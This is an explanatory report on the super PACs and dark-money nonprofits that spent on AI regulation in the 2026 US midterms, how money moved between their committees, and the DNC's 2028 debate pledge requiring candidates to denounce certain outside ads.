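# Money transfers between AI policy committees and the DNC's 2028 rule on denouncing outside ads

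## What are super PACs and dark-money nonprofits, and which of them fight over AI regulation?

Super PACs and "dark money" nonprofits are outside groups that spend money on American elections but aren't part of any candidate's campaign. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited amounts, and the nonprofits can usually keep their donors' names secret. Before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, two rival sets of these groups put tens of millions of dollars into congressional races, one seeking lighter regulation of AI and the other stricter. Both moved money among their own committees before spending it on ads. On 23 November the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the Democratic Party's governing body, announced that presidential candidates must denounce certain outside ads to take part in its 2028 primary debates. Whether that rule could cover groups like these depends largely on how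 US law classifies them.

### What the law lets each kind of group do

The US Federal Election Commission (FEC) collects campaign finance reports and enforces federal campaign finance law. Under its rules, an ordinary political action committee (PAC) may give money directly to candidates but faces tight limits. For example, the PAC of the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC can take at most $5,000 a year from a donor, according to The Intercept's *Who's Spending in Your Congressional Election?*, a guide to the groups active in 2026.

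A super PAC may not give to candidates or coordinate its ads with them, but it can accept unlimited sums from individuals, companies, unions and other political committees. Super PACs spend most of their money on independent expenditures, which pay for messages that expressly urge a candidate's election or defeat and are made without the involvement of any campaign or party. The ban on coordination means, roughly, that a super PAC and a campaign may publicly share a goal but may not plan an ad's script, timing or audience together.

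Such committees could not exist before 2010. In January of that year, the Supreme Court's decision in *Citizens United v. FEC* struck down a ban on corporate spending for independent political messages and gave unions the same freedom. The majority reasoned that such spending neither corrupts candidates nor appears to.

That settled who may spend, but not who may give to a group that spends. A small organisation, SpeechNow.org, already had a case in the courts on that question. It wanted to collect large gifts from individuals and use them only for independent ads. PBS reported, citing an FEC spokeswoman, that under the rules of the time a PAC that spent more than $1,000 on such ads could take only $5,000 a year from any one person. SpeechNow argued that capping gifts to such a group restricts speech just as capping its ads would. A district court disagreed and, according to the FEC's summary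 of the case, held that the government's interests were important enough to justify the limit.

The appeals court in Washington unanimously reversed that on 26 March 2010. Building on *Citizens United*, the court reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt a candidate, neither can a donation that funds only such spending, and that without a danger of corruption the government has no ground for a cap. The judges left the duty to register and report in place. Later in 2010 the FEC combined the two rulings in advisory opinions that let these committees take company and union money as well. *What You Need To Know About SpeechNow* (2017), from the Institute for Free Speech, points out that *SpeechNow* created super PACs, although people usually credit *Citizens United*.

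The Institute welcomes the ruling as protection for people who want to pool their money and speak. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, wants the whole framework overturned. Its *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) argues that a tiny group of very wealthy donors now drowns out everyone else, and calls for tougher enforcement of the coordination rules. Coordination is the weak point in the courts' reasoning, because their argument that unlimited money cannot corrupt holds only if the spending is independent.

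A 501(c)(4) nonprofit, named after a paragraph of the US tax code, is by contrast a "social welfare" organisation. It may do some election work, provided that this is not its main activity, and it answers mostly to the tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS).

Outsiders get to see far less of it. A super PAC must report its receipts and its spending to the FEC, so anyone can look up who gave to it and whom it paid. A 501(c)(4) generally need not name its donors at all. It can also run "issue ads" that mention a candidate and comment on his or her record. If those ads avoid phrases such as "vote for", "elect" or "defeat", the news outlet NOTUS explains, the group owes only an annual filing with the IRS that gives the total it raised. (A separate FEC rule covers some broadcast ads that name a candidate shortly before a vote.)

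"Dark money" is election spending whose original donors the public cannot see. The Intercept calls the term loosely defined, and people sometimes use it for any outside spending they dislike. The useful test is whether anyone can identify the person or company that first provided the money. A super PAC can fail that test without breaking any rule. When a nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the super PAC lists the nonprofit as its donor, and the public usually cannot trace the money further.

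### Leading the Future

Several groups spend on AI policy, including Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit backed by White House adviser David Sacks. Two networks, or sets of legally separate groups that share funders, leadership or purpose, are by far the largest.

The older of the two, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 and took its design from Fairshake, a super PAC with money from cryptocurrency companies and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Fairshake spent heavily in the 2024 elections, through one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, and helped unseat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator and crypto sceptic. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*, reported that Leading the Future hoped to repeat that success. Its leaders are Josh Vlasto, who is also a strategist for Fairshake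 and once worked for the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer, and Zac Moffatt, who was digital director for the Republican Mitt Romney's campaign.

The network's central super PAC is also called Leading the Future. Think Big is its super PAC for Democratic races, and American Mission is its super PAC for Republican ones. Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, runs issue campaigns. Another super PAC, Building the Future, backs candidates who favour data centres and started running ads only in mid-October 2026, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a project that tracks political spending by industry.

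Leading the Future's launch statement, which Georgia CEO reprinted as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), gives its mission as keeping the United States the global leader in AI. In practice, the group demands a "national regulatory framework", a phrase NOTUS calls a euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws. That reading has some support, since earlier in 2025 both OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the Senate rejected. But Vlasto and Moffatt have said that their framework would protect users and families, and a federal law could override state laws and still impose real obligations.

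Nearly all the money that the lead committee has reported comes from two sources. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them, and Andreessen Horowitz's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $50 million. The AI search company Perplexity gave another $100,000, which brings the total to the $75.1 million that Citation Needed counts for the committee. The Brockmans gave in a personal capacity, and OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterms. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* treats that distinction with some scepticism because the gifts are so large.

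### Public First Action

The rival network formed a few months later in response to the first. Two former members of Congress, Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, founded Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) nonprofit at the centre of this network. The first network is centred on a super PAC instead. Public First Action gives to three super PACs: Public First PAC, which works with both parties; Jobs and Democracy PAC, for Democrats; and Defending Our Values PAC, for Republicans.

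A spokesman told The Intercept that Public First Action did not establish these three groups and that they are "aligned" with it but independent. That may well be legally correct. But Carson leads the Democratic arm, Stewart leads the Republican one, and the nonprofit they founded together funds both, which makes this a network in the same sense as Leading the Future.

When Anthropic (2026), which makes the AI model Claude, announced its first gift to the group in February, it listed their shared priorities. Both want AI companies to show the public how they manage risks. They want a federal framework too, but would let Congress override state laws only if it enacts stronger safeguards. They also support export controls on AI chips and targeted rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks.

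Both sides say they want a federal framework, but they disagree about how strict it should be and what should happen to state laws in the meantime. Neither side believes the other's stated aims. Public First Action has accused Leading the Future of fighting all regulation while claiming to want a federal standard. Citation Needed's *Public First* records that critics of Anthropic suspect the policies it promotes would help its own business. Anthropic responds that good AI governance means more scrutiny of companies like itself.

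Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. The group cannot use either gift to influence any candidate's election, a restriction Anthropic (2026) repeated when it announced the second. On 30 June, the group said it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given only the first $20 million by then, so about three quarters came from others, whom the group does not intend to name. These figures do not support Citation Needed's description of the network as "funded chiefly" by Anthropic.

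Donors who gave directly to its super PACs do appear in FEC reports. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to Public First PAC. The gifts Citation Needed lists from Anthropic employees, including Amodei's, total about $3.2 million.

Each network therefore includes a nonprofit whose donors are mostly hidden from the public. Leading the Future's super PAC has transferred money to its nonprofit, while Public First Action, a nonprofit, has transferred money to its super PACs. When Transformer compared the AI nonprofits during the 2026 campaign, it found that only Public First Action had funded its super PACs so far.

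### Why each network has two party arms

Separate arms for each party let a donor support only one side. The investor Ron Conway gave $500,000 to Think Big, and a company of the venture capitalist Joe Lonsdale gave $250,000 to American Mission. Separate arms also help persuade voters. Shanna Ports, a lawyer at the Campaign Legal Center who used to work in the FEC's enforcement division, told The Intercept that Republican voters are less likely to trust a message from a super PAC that also supports Democrats, and vice versa.

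AI super PACs have tailored their ads to voters in both parties. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), which draws on an analysis of more than 300 online video ad campaigns, describes four such ads, none of which mentioned AI. Think Big praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, for having fought "MAGA", Donald Trump's movement, while American Mission praised Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future funded both. In Texas, the other network backed Carlos De La Cruz, a Republican, through Defending Our Values and Colin Allred, a Democrat, through Jobs and Democracy.

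| Group | Legal type | Party served | Position on AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leading the Future network** | | | |
| Leading the Future | Super PAC | Both | Lighter, with one federal framework over state laws |
| Think Big | Super PAC | Democrats | Same |
| American Mission | Super PAC | Republicans | Same |
| Building the Future | Super PAC | None stated; has backed a Republican | Same; focus on data centres |
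| Build American AI | 501(c)(4) nonprofit | None | Same |
| **Public First network** | | | |
| Public First Action | 501(c)(4) nonprofit | Both | Stricter; state laws stay unless Congress goes further |
| Public First PAC | Super PAC | Both | Same |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Super PAC | Democrats | Same |
| Defending Our Values PAC | Super PAC | Republicans | Same |

### How much money is involved

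Totals differ a lot, mainly because the groups' announcements include their nonprofits and FEC reports do not. In January 2026 Leading the Future announced that its committees and nonprofits had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Its FEC report for its lead committee lists receipts of $50.3 million from 15 August to 31 December (Leading the Future, 2026). Koltai attributes the $125 million to FEC filings but may have used the announced figure, since the named gifts to the lead committee in Citation Needed's list total about $75 million.

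By April the network's announced total had passed $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. In July CNBC (2026) put the two sides' combined total at more than $200 million, also using the groups' own figures.

The two networks had spent much less than that on races by the end of the primaries. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found in FEC records that they had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on a single candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York state legislator, had written one of the first state AI safety laws and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Think Big paid for ads against him, and Jobs and Democracy paid for ads supporting him.

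## What does the DNC's 2028 debate pledge require?

To appear in the party's 2028 presidential primary debates, a Democratic candidate must sign the DNC's Presidential Primary Fair Campaign Practices Pledge. If the DNC later finds that certain outside ads promote the candidate or attack a Democratic rival, the candidate must denounce the spending or stay out of the debates. The pledge does not bind the groups behind the ads, so they can keep running them. It covers only the presidential primary and would not have applied to the AI networks' spending on Alex Bores's run for the House.

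The fullest public account of the rules is the DNC's web page, *2028 Democratic Primary Process*. The party acknowledges there that it has no legal authority to ban super PACs or dark-money groups. However, its Charter lets it provide "a code of fair campaign practices" for presidential candidates, and it controls who debates. Candidates sign the pledge, not the web page, so the pledge's wording governs if the two differ. They match on the central point. *What the DNC's 'Fair Campaign Practices' Pledge Means for Super PACs* (Greenwood, 2026) quotes a sentence from the pledge that lists the same media and the same two kinds of message as the web page.

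The DNC (2026) plans 12 debates, five in 2027 and seven in 2028. The first two are due in June and July 2027 and the last in March 2028, though the party may change the schedule. This is similar to the 2020 contest, when the party held 11 debates starting in June 2019, according to ABC News' *Democrats holding 12 debates in 2028 cycle, requiring candidates denounce 'dark money'* (2026). Six of the 2028 debates will be in the early-voting states of South Carolina, Nevada, New Hampshire, New Mexico, Michigan and Virginia. If many candidates qualify, an early debate may run over two nights, with at most 20 candidates in total.

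To qualify for the debates, candidates must sign the pledge, reach thresholds in polling and other measures of support, such as grassroots fundraising, and follow the party's rules on choosing delegates. One of those rules, Rule 21, works much like the pledge. If anyone campaigns for a candidate in an early state contest that the party has not sanctioned, the candidate must denounce the effort to qualify for the debates.

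### Which ads count

The pledge requires a candidate to denounce an ad only if it meets three conditions. Its sponsor must be a 501(c)(4) nonprofit or a super PAC, which the DNC defines as a federal committee that "raises and spends outside of federal contribution limits and source restrictions". The ad must promote the candidate's own bid for the nomination or oppose a Democratic rival's. It must also be a television, radio, digital, billboard or mail ad.

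| Condition | Inside the pledge | Outside the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | 501(c)(4) nonprofits, super PACs | Trade associations, labour unions, limited liability companies (LLCs), corporations |
| Message | Promotes the candidate or opposes a Democratic rival in the presidential primary | Attacks only Republicans, or concerns the general election or a House or Senate race |
| Medium | Television, radio, digital, billboard, mail | Text messages, door-to-door canvassing, robocalls |

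The DNC states most of these exclusions in general terms, as any other kind of organisation or medium. Moore (2026), in *DNC Ties 2028 Debate Stage to a Pledge Against Dark Money*, lists the specific organisations and activities that the pledge doesn't cover. Text messages are the least obvious item on the list, since "digital" advertising could easily include them. An ordinary PAC, which has to respect the federal contribution limits, and a rich candidate's own money also seem to fall outside the DNC's definition.

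The pledge covers only advertising, which leaves out much of what super PACs now do. A Democratic operative who has worked for such groups gave Greenwood the example of Never Back Down, the main super PAC behind Florida governor Ron DeSantis's 2024 run for the Republican nomination. Besides running ads, it hosted campaign-style events with DeSantis as a "special guest" and sent a large field operation into Iowa. If a super PAC did the same for a Democrat in 2028, the pledge would require the candidate to denounce its ads but not its events or field work.

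The DNC also says that outside groups may fundraise and "build infrastructure" throughout the primary to prepare for the general election. A transfer from one group to another isn't advertising, so the published terms would not require anyone to denounce the transfer itself.

The DNC files these rules under "dark money", but the pledge covers super PACs that name all their donors as well as those funded by anonymous nonprofit money. Two DNC members who helped craft the plan also use the term in this wider sense. Zogby (2026), in *A Major Taboo Was Broken at the DNC Last Weekend*, defines dark money as election spending that escapes federal limits or reporting requirements, and Cohen and Zogby (2026), in *We're Longtime DNC Members—and We Support Ken Martin*, equate it with "corporate and billionaire super PACs".

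The test therefore misses some ads. An LLC can often buy an ad without revealing its owners, and candidates would not have to denounce that ad. They also would not have to denounce an ad that Andreessen Horowitz or Anthropic bought in its own name, although the pledge would cover the same ad from a super PAC in either AI network.

The pledge seems to cover a wider range of messages than the federal definition of an independent expenditure. Its test for an ad's message is only whether the ad "promotes" or "opposes" a candidacy, even without express words such as "vote for". An issue ad that praises a senator's record on AI during a presidential primary might well promote the senator's candidacy in that sense, but this is an interpretation of the published wording, and the DNC has not yet decided any case.

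### From complaint to denunciation

Each campaign that signs must designate one representative to send reports to the DNC and receive them, and only that person may report an ad. Voters, journalists, watchdog groups and candidates who have refused to sign cannot start a case. ABC News describes reporting as mandatory for campaigns, but the DNC writes on its page that a representative "may" report spending. If the DNC's wording governs, no one has to act on an ad that no campaign reports.

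The DNC then evaluates the complaint. If it finds that the ad meets the test, it tells the campaigns concerned before the qualifying period for the next debate and gives them a uniform statement to complete. Because candidates don't write their own denunciations, they should have little room to soften the wording. Before each debate, the media companies hosting it announce who has qualified, which depends partly on compliance with the pledge.

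The DNC's page refers to "spending that violates the pledge", which is a little misleading. A candidate breaks the pledge by failing to denounce the spending. The spending itself doesn't break it, ABC News explains, because candidates can't control what outside groups do.

Accounts of the penalty differ slightly. ABC News reports that a candidate who fails to denounce outside ads becomes ineligible for the next scheduled debate, while Moore writes that the bar lasts until the candidate complies. The two rules probably have the same effect, since the DNC will check compliance before every debate. A candidate who missed one deadline and then completed the statement would be excluded from one debate. The penalty for joining a debate the DNC has not sanctioned is harsher. The candidate loses eligibility for future DNC debates, and the party mentions no way to regain it.

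Each debate will have its own deadline for complaints, and anything a campaign reports after the deadline counts only towards the next debate. An ad that first runs in the final days before a debate may therefore have no consequence until that debate is over. After the last debate, which the party plans for March 2028, the DNC will have no more debates to exclude candidates from, although states normally vote until June.

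An ad that supports a candidate must be denounced only by that candidate, while an ad that attacks a candidate must be denounced by all of that candidate's Democratic opponents. The DNC gives no reason for the difference, but it is often unclear whom an attack ad is meant to help, and a rule that depended on identifying the beneficiary would lead to disputes. Under the DNC's rule, candidates will have to denounce ads they had nothing to do with and may never have seen. In a field of 20, a single attack ad could require 19 statements.

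Under a further rule, a candidate has to denounce a specific organisation's spending only once. Suppose four candidates, A, B, C and D, have all signed the pledge, an outside super PAC runs the following ads in order, and the DNC upholds a complaint about each.

| Ad | Who falls under the rule | Who still has to complete a statement |
|---|---|---|
| First ad supporting A | A | A |
| Second ad supporting A | A | Nobody, since A has already done so |
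| Ad attacking B | A, C and D | C and D |
| Ad attacking A | B, C and D | B |

After the fourth ad, all four candidates have denounced the super PAC. On the published terms, it could then run any number of ads for or against any of them without a candidate having to complete another statement. If a second super PAC ran ads, the requirement would start again for that group. The pledge's effect may therefore depend heavily on whether the DNC treats linked committees as one organisation or several.

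Ads that run before a candidate enters the race also count. If a campaign reports such spending and the DNC finds that it meets the test, the candidate must denounce it after launching. Without this provision, a super PAC could spend months promoting an undeclared candidate and stop on the day of the announcement. Read literally, the provision might also require late entrants to denounce attacks on their new rivals that ran long before they joined.

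The DNC will post a public tracker on its website that lists every complaint a campaign submits, the status of each complaint, and the denunciations. Complaints the DNC rejects should appear there too.

The pledge also bars a campaign from entering a joint fundraising agreement with any Democratic Party committee, or requesting or approving ads by a state or local party committee, until its candidate becomes the presumptive nominee. If the campaign approved such ads, it must refund the party committee. Otherwise, it must denounce them as it would an outside group's ads.

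### How the DNC arrived at the pledge

Moore writes that the DNC refused to let its Resolutions Committee vote on a proposal about dark money in party primaries in September 2022 and again in February 2023. The news site Common Dreams also counts two refusals within five months. Zogby, who took part in the reformers' campaign, dates its failures to 2023 and 2024, so either those dates are slightly off or the reformers lost more often than the press reported.

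Pressure on the DNC to limit outside money in its primaries grew in 2025. Ken Martin became DNC chair that February, and in June Senator Bernie Sanders and seven Democratic senators asked party leaders to ban super PACs and dark money from the party's primaries. The state parties in Arizona and North Carolina sought the same for their own primaries. *DNC Chair Moves to Confront Corporate and Dark Money in 2028 Primaries* (Moore, 2025) reported that Jaime Harrison, a former DNC chair, replied that party rules could not bind super PACs and told the senators to "just pass a damn bill". Seventeen months later Harrison endorsed the pledge. His statement appears with those of Sanders and Senator Elizabeth Warren in the DNC's *WTAS* (2026), a collection of supportive statements.

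In August 2025 Martin put forward a resolution directing a new reform committee to propose "real, enforceable steps" to eliminate unlimited corporate and dark money from the 2028 presidential primary. The resolutions panel approved it unanimously in the last week of August, according to *ECU Celebrates DNC Move to Limit Corporate and Dark Money* (2025), a statement by End Citizens United, which campaigns for stricter campaign finance law. The DNC's members then passed it.

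Zogby says Martin limited the pledge to presidential primaries because the party has more control over those than over other contests, and because he did not want to suggest that Democrats would disarm unilaterally against Republicans in a general election. The resolution conceded that a lasting solution would have to come from Congress, including a constitutional amendment to overturn *Citizens United*.

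The draft left some large questions to the committee. Moore pointed out in 2025 that it did not explicitly mention super PACs. It was also unclear whether the DNC would object to a super PAC funded by a billionaire's personal fortune or by a trade association. The pledge settles these questions by covering every super PAC, whoever funds it. It does not cover trade associations that buy their own ads.

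Larry Cohen, a DNC member who chairs the progressive group Our Revolution, had already argued in 2025 that candidates who welcome independent expenditures should be kept out of debates. The DNC adopted a milder rule that lets candidates benefit from the ads, and even be glad of them, as long as they complete the statement.

At the DNC's April 2026 meeting in New Orleans, some members submitted a resolution to ban dark money from groups that support AI and cryptocurrency interests. The Resolutions Committee removed the mention of those groups, and after a floor debate the full membership defeated a motion to restore it. Zogby, who was there, took comfort that the general resolution would apply to dark money from every source. The terms the DNC has since published don't single out any industry, so the same rules apply to an ad from an AI group as to one from any other super PAC or 501(c)(4).

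The task force Martin set up to work out the details delivered its recommendations in late June 2026, its co-chairs told Moore. On 12 August, Cohen and Zogby wrote that Martin would present "a comprehensive plan" to ban dark money from presidential primaries at a party meeting in Austin that week. The pledge the DNC announced on 23 November does not ban any outside spending. Either the plan was weakened in the autumn, or Cohen and Zogby, who helped develop it, used the word "ban" loosely.

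Even in this form, the pledge asks Democratic candidates to do the opposite of what some of them have done before. During the 2020 primary, Joe Biden's campaign publicly dropped its opposition to super PACs, and one that supported him launched soon afterwards (Otterbein, 2026, *DNC limits 2028 primary candidates' ties to big-money groups*). Experts who spoke to Schneid (2026), in *To Debate in 2028, Democrats Will Have to Disavow Dark Money*, had doubts about both the pledge's enforcement and its effect.

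### What the DNC has yet to publish

The DNC appears to have issued nothing further on the pledge by the start of December 2026. It has promised to announce in January 2027 the exact dates of the first two debates and the polling and fundraising criteria for them. The deadlines for reporting ads will follow "in the coming months". Campaigns are still waiting for the full reporting process and the uniform statement. The statement's wording matters because it is more awkward for a candidate to have to reject a group by name than to have to regret outside spending in general.

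The DNC does not say on its page who will rule on complaints, what evidence a campaign must supply, how quickly a ruling will come or whether a candidate can appeal. It has a Debate Planning Committee led by Minyon Moore, a veteran Democratic strategist, and Roger Lau, the DNC's executive director, but has not said whether complaints will go to them. The speed of a ruling could decide a close case, since a complaint that arrives just before a deadline leaves little time for a ruling and a reply.

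The test's key terms also need defining. An ad that compares two candidates' records may promote one, oppose the other, or do both, and who has to denounce it depends on how the ad is classified. "Digital" advertising surely includes online video, but whether it includes a post that a super PAC pays an influencer to write is less clear.

All of this could still change, since the DNC says it will keep assessing the state of the race and adjust the debate process as it sees fit. It has also dropped a rule about political money before. Moore notes that in August 2018 it abandoned its policy of refusing donations from fossil fuel companies' PACs.

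## How did money move between the AI committees before it paid for ads?

In both AI networks, the committees that bought ads about candidates got nearly all their money from other groups in the same network. Think Big had raised $25.03 million by 14 October 2026, including $24.5 million from Leading the Future, according to the *Think Big* page in Transformer's campaign finance tracker. The DNC's pledge does not cover such transfers, but they affect how it applies because the group that buys an ad is not the group that first raised the money.

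Most of these transfers appear in public records. Transformer's *About This Tracker* explains that the tracker uses Schedule A of a super PAC's FEC report for receipts, Schedule B for payments out and Schedule E for independent expenditures. A transfer between two super PACs should therefore appear twice, on the sender's Schedule B and on the recipient's Schedule A. When a 501(c)(4) nonprofit pays a super PAC, only the super PAC's report shows the payment, since the nonprofit doesn't file these reports.

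### Leading the Future's transfers

Koltai, a researcher at the investigative outlet Bellingcat, found that Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million by the eve of the election. That included $20 million each to Think Big and American Mission.

In its first months, through the end of 2025, Leading the Future paid out only $11.04 million of the $50.3 million it received, according to its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026). Nearly all of that went out in two $5 million transfers, one to each party arm, which Transformer dates to 15 December. The committee sent each arm another $5 million on 24 February 2026. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that it sent them $10 million each in the second quarter and still had $31.5 million in the bank at the end of June.

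That makes $20 million each by 30 June, which matches Koltai's figures. But Think Big reported receiving another $4.5 million from Leading the Future by mid-October. Koltai's total of $52 million seems to include these later months. Leading the Future had paid out $24.4 million by the end of March and roughly $20 million more by the end of June, so about $7 million must have left its account after that, probably including the extra $4.5 million for Think Big.

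Leading the Future also sent $3 million in the first quarter of 2026 to American Mission Florida, which Axios describes as a state-level political committee. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group that campaigns against the network, called the committee a previously unreported subsidiary that would "presumably" spend on the race for governor. State committees generally report to state authorities, so tracing this money further requires Florida's records rather than the FEC's.

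The payments to Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, are less clear. NOTUS reported that Leading the Future gave it $5 million in 2025, the same amount it gave each party arm. But the committee's own filing shows that it paid out only $1.04 million that year apart from the two transfers to the party arms. Of that, $539,000 went to running costs, and the other $500,000 appears under "other disbursements", where a gift to a nonprofit would normally go. The nonprofit could therefore have received about $500,000 from Leading the Future in 2025, but not much more.

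Build American AI very likely had other money. The network said it held $70 million at the end of 2025, while Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found $49.6 million in the super PACs' filings. The remaining $20 million or so was presumably with Build American AI or another affiliated nonprofit, since donors can give to a nonprofit directly.

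### Public First's transfers

Most of the money in the Public First network went directly from the nonprofit, Public First Action, to the two party arms. The rest went through Public First PAC, which collected donations from individuals and passed them on.

Koltai found that the nonprofit Public First Action gave away $24.3 million in total: $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values and $1 million to Public First PAC. Citation Needed lists dated payments of $50,000 on 24 December 2025, $5.5 million between 17 and 24 February 2026 (including the $1 million for Public First PAC) and $3 million on 16 April. Axios reported that Jobs and Democracy alone received nearly $10 million from Public First Action in the second quarter. This leaves almost $6 million, most of which probably moved after June.

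Public First PAC passed most of its money to other committees. By 30 June 2026 it had received $4.91 million and paid out $4.42 million, according to Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026). Of the money paid out, $4.34 million went to other committees and about $77,000 went to running costs. In the first quarter the PAC sent $740,000 to Jobs and Democracy and $300,000 to Defending Our Values. In the second quarter it sent $3.3 million, all to Jobs and Democracy.

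Public First PAC held some of this money for no more than a few days. Between 8 and 11 June, four Anthropic employees and one from Google DeepMind gave the PAC $2.4 million. On 12 June, according to Transformer, it sent $2 million to Jobs and Democracy, which was spending heavily on Alex Bores's primary that quarter. After June, Public First PAC raised and passed on almost nothing.

| Period | From Leading the Future | From Public First Action | From Public First PAC |
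|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | $5m to Think Big; $5m to American Mission | $0.05m to a party arm | Nothing |
| January to March 2026 | $5m to Think Big; $5m to American Mission; $3m to American Mission Florida | $1m to Public First PAC; $4.5m to the party arms | $0.74m to Jobs and Democracy; $0.3m to Defending Our Values |
| April to June 2026 | $10m to Think Big; $10m to American Mission | Nearly $10m to Jobs and Democracy; $3m probably to Defending Our Values | $3.3m to Jobs and Democracy |
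| July to October 2026 | $4.5m to Think Big | Almost $6m to the party arms (estimate) | Almost nothing |

The two networks also divided their money between the parties differently. Leading the Future gave its arms equal sums on the same schedule until the summer. The other network gave about $19.5 million to Jobs and Democracy and about $8.2 million to Defending Our Values.

### Counting the same money twice

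Koltai's figures for the transfers add up as follows:

$20m + $20m + $1m + $15.4m + $7.9m + $4.3m = $68.6m

This sum counts money each time it moved, and some of it moved twice. The nonprofit Public First Action gave Public First PAC $1 million, and the PAC then sent $4.3 million to the party arms. If that $4.3 million included all of the nonprofit's $1 million, the sum counts that $1 million twice.

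In the first quarter, Public First PAC took in about $500,000 from individuals and $1 million from the nonprofit, and passed on $1.04 million. Even if it passed on all the money from individuals, at least $540,000 must have come from the nonprofit. So between $540,000 and $1 million moved twice, and the two networks transferred roughly $68 million, counting each dollar once. The sum of all known transfers, including the later $4.5 million for Think Big and the $3 million for Florida, is $76.1 million.

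Double counting distorts totals much more when someone adds up what each committee "raised". A committee's receipts include transfers, so a gift that the lead committee passes to its arm counts as money raised by both. Leading the Future's network at the end of 2025 is a simple example.

| Committee | Reported receipts | From Leading the Future | New money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $50.3m | None | $50.3m |
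| Think Big | $5.5m | $5m | $0.5m |
| American Mission | $5.25m | $5m | $0.25m |
| Total | $61.05m | $10m | $51.05m |

Bloomberg Government reported $50.8 million for the network, which is the new money excluding about $200,000 of bank interest. Adding up the committees' receipts would have given $61 million. By mid-October 2026 the gap was much wider, with the three committees reaching at least $120 million in receipts but only about $76 million from donors.

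Counting the same payment twice can inflate totals further. On 22 August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz's management company gave Leading the Future $25 million. The filing lists that payment under the company's name, then lists $12.5 million each for Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz to show how it divides between the partners. The firm and its founders gave another $25 million in February 2026. Adding $50 million for the firm, $50 million for its founders and $25 million for the Brockmans gives $125 million. This double count, rather than the network's own announcement, may explain Koltai's figure of $125 million.

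People who track this money for a living make such errors too. Molly White warns in *Tech Influence Watch*, a project of the newsletter Citation Needed, that industry contributions, PAC funds and PAC spending "aren't additive", because they show the same money at three stages. She had earlier counted transfers from Fairshake to its two arms as new money, and had to lower an estimate of crypto PAC fundraising from $203 million to $187 million. Citation Needed now puts the Leading the Future network's combined total at $80.8 million, which seems to include one of the $5 million transfers to Think Big. Without that transfer, the total would be about $75.8 million.

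Only some of the transfers should be subtracted. Leading the Future's FEC report already lists its donors when it pays Think Big, so that payment adds no new money. Public First Action's donors don't appear in any FEC report, so the money first enters the FEC's records when it pays Jobs and Democracy, and a fair total for the network's super PACs has to include it once.

Citation Needed seems to have missed some of this money. In October it showed the Public First committees raising $12.9 million and spending $23.3 million on ads. It gave Jobs and Democracy's receipts as $2.9 million, while Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* gives $20.74 million up to 30 September. Different spellings of a donor's name may explain part of the gap. Transformer lists $12.75 million from "Public First Action Inc" and $2.65 million from "Public First Action" as if they were separate donors, and Citation Needed's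 lower figure is consistent with counting only the smaller sum. Citation Needed does warn that different reporting schedules can make committees appear to have spent more than they raised.

Public First Action had announced $80 million by June. Adding the super PACs' receipts to that figure would count most of the group's $24.3 million in transfers twice.

### What the post-election reports will add

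The known transfers are a minimum because, at the start of December, Transformer's figures for receipts stopped at 14 October for Think Big and at 30 September for both Jobs and Democracy and Public First PAC. Super PACs' reports for 15 October to 23 November were not due until 3 December. *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed by MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Donald Trump, covers those weeks and carries that date.

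At least one more transfer probably took place. Building the Future, the network's data-centre committee, had raised nothing by 30 September, but Transformer's *Building the Future* shows it later spent $2.51 million on ads for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. According to Citation Needed, the committee has the same core backers as the rest of the network. The money most likely came from Leading the Future, but this can't be confirmed until Building the Future files its first report of receipts.

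Ad spending totals are easier to keep up to date, because super PACs must report ad spending within 24 hours in the last weeks before an election. By early December, the Leading the Future network had spent $37.6 million on ads in 50 races, and Jobs and Democracy had spent $18.5 million. Defending Our Values had spent $7.4 million when Citation Needed counted in October. These figures add up to about $63.5 million, compared with the $50.7 million that Sledge found for the primaries.

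### Why the transfers are lawful

A super PAC may accept unlimited sums from other political committees and from 501(c)(4) nonprofits. Under the reasoning in *SpeechNow*, a gift for independent ads may be unlimited whether it arrives directly or through two other groups.

The law is stricter with ordinary PACs, which give money to candidates. It treats PACs under common control as a single donor, because otherwise one company could set up ten of them and give a candidate ten times the limit. Super PACs have no such limit, so Leading the Future can't spend more by dividing its money among several committees.

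Federal law forbids contributing in another person's name. Usually, a donor gives money to friends or employees, known as straw donors, who then contribute it as if it were their own. The ban also covers gifts to super PACs, even though those gifts can be any size, because using a straw donor makes the public report false.

An ordinary transfer doesn't do that. Think Big's report names Leading the Future as its donor, and Leading the Future did own the money and choose to send it. Leading the Future's own report names the people who supplied the money.

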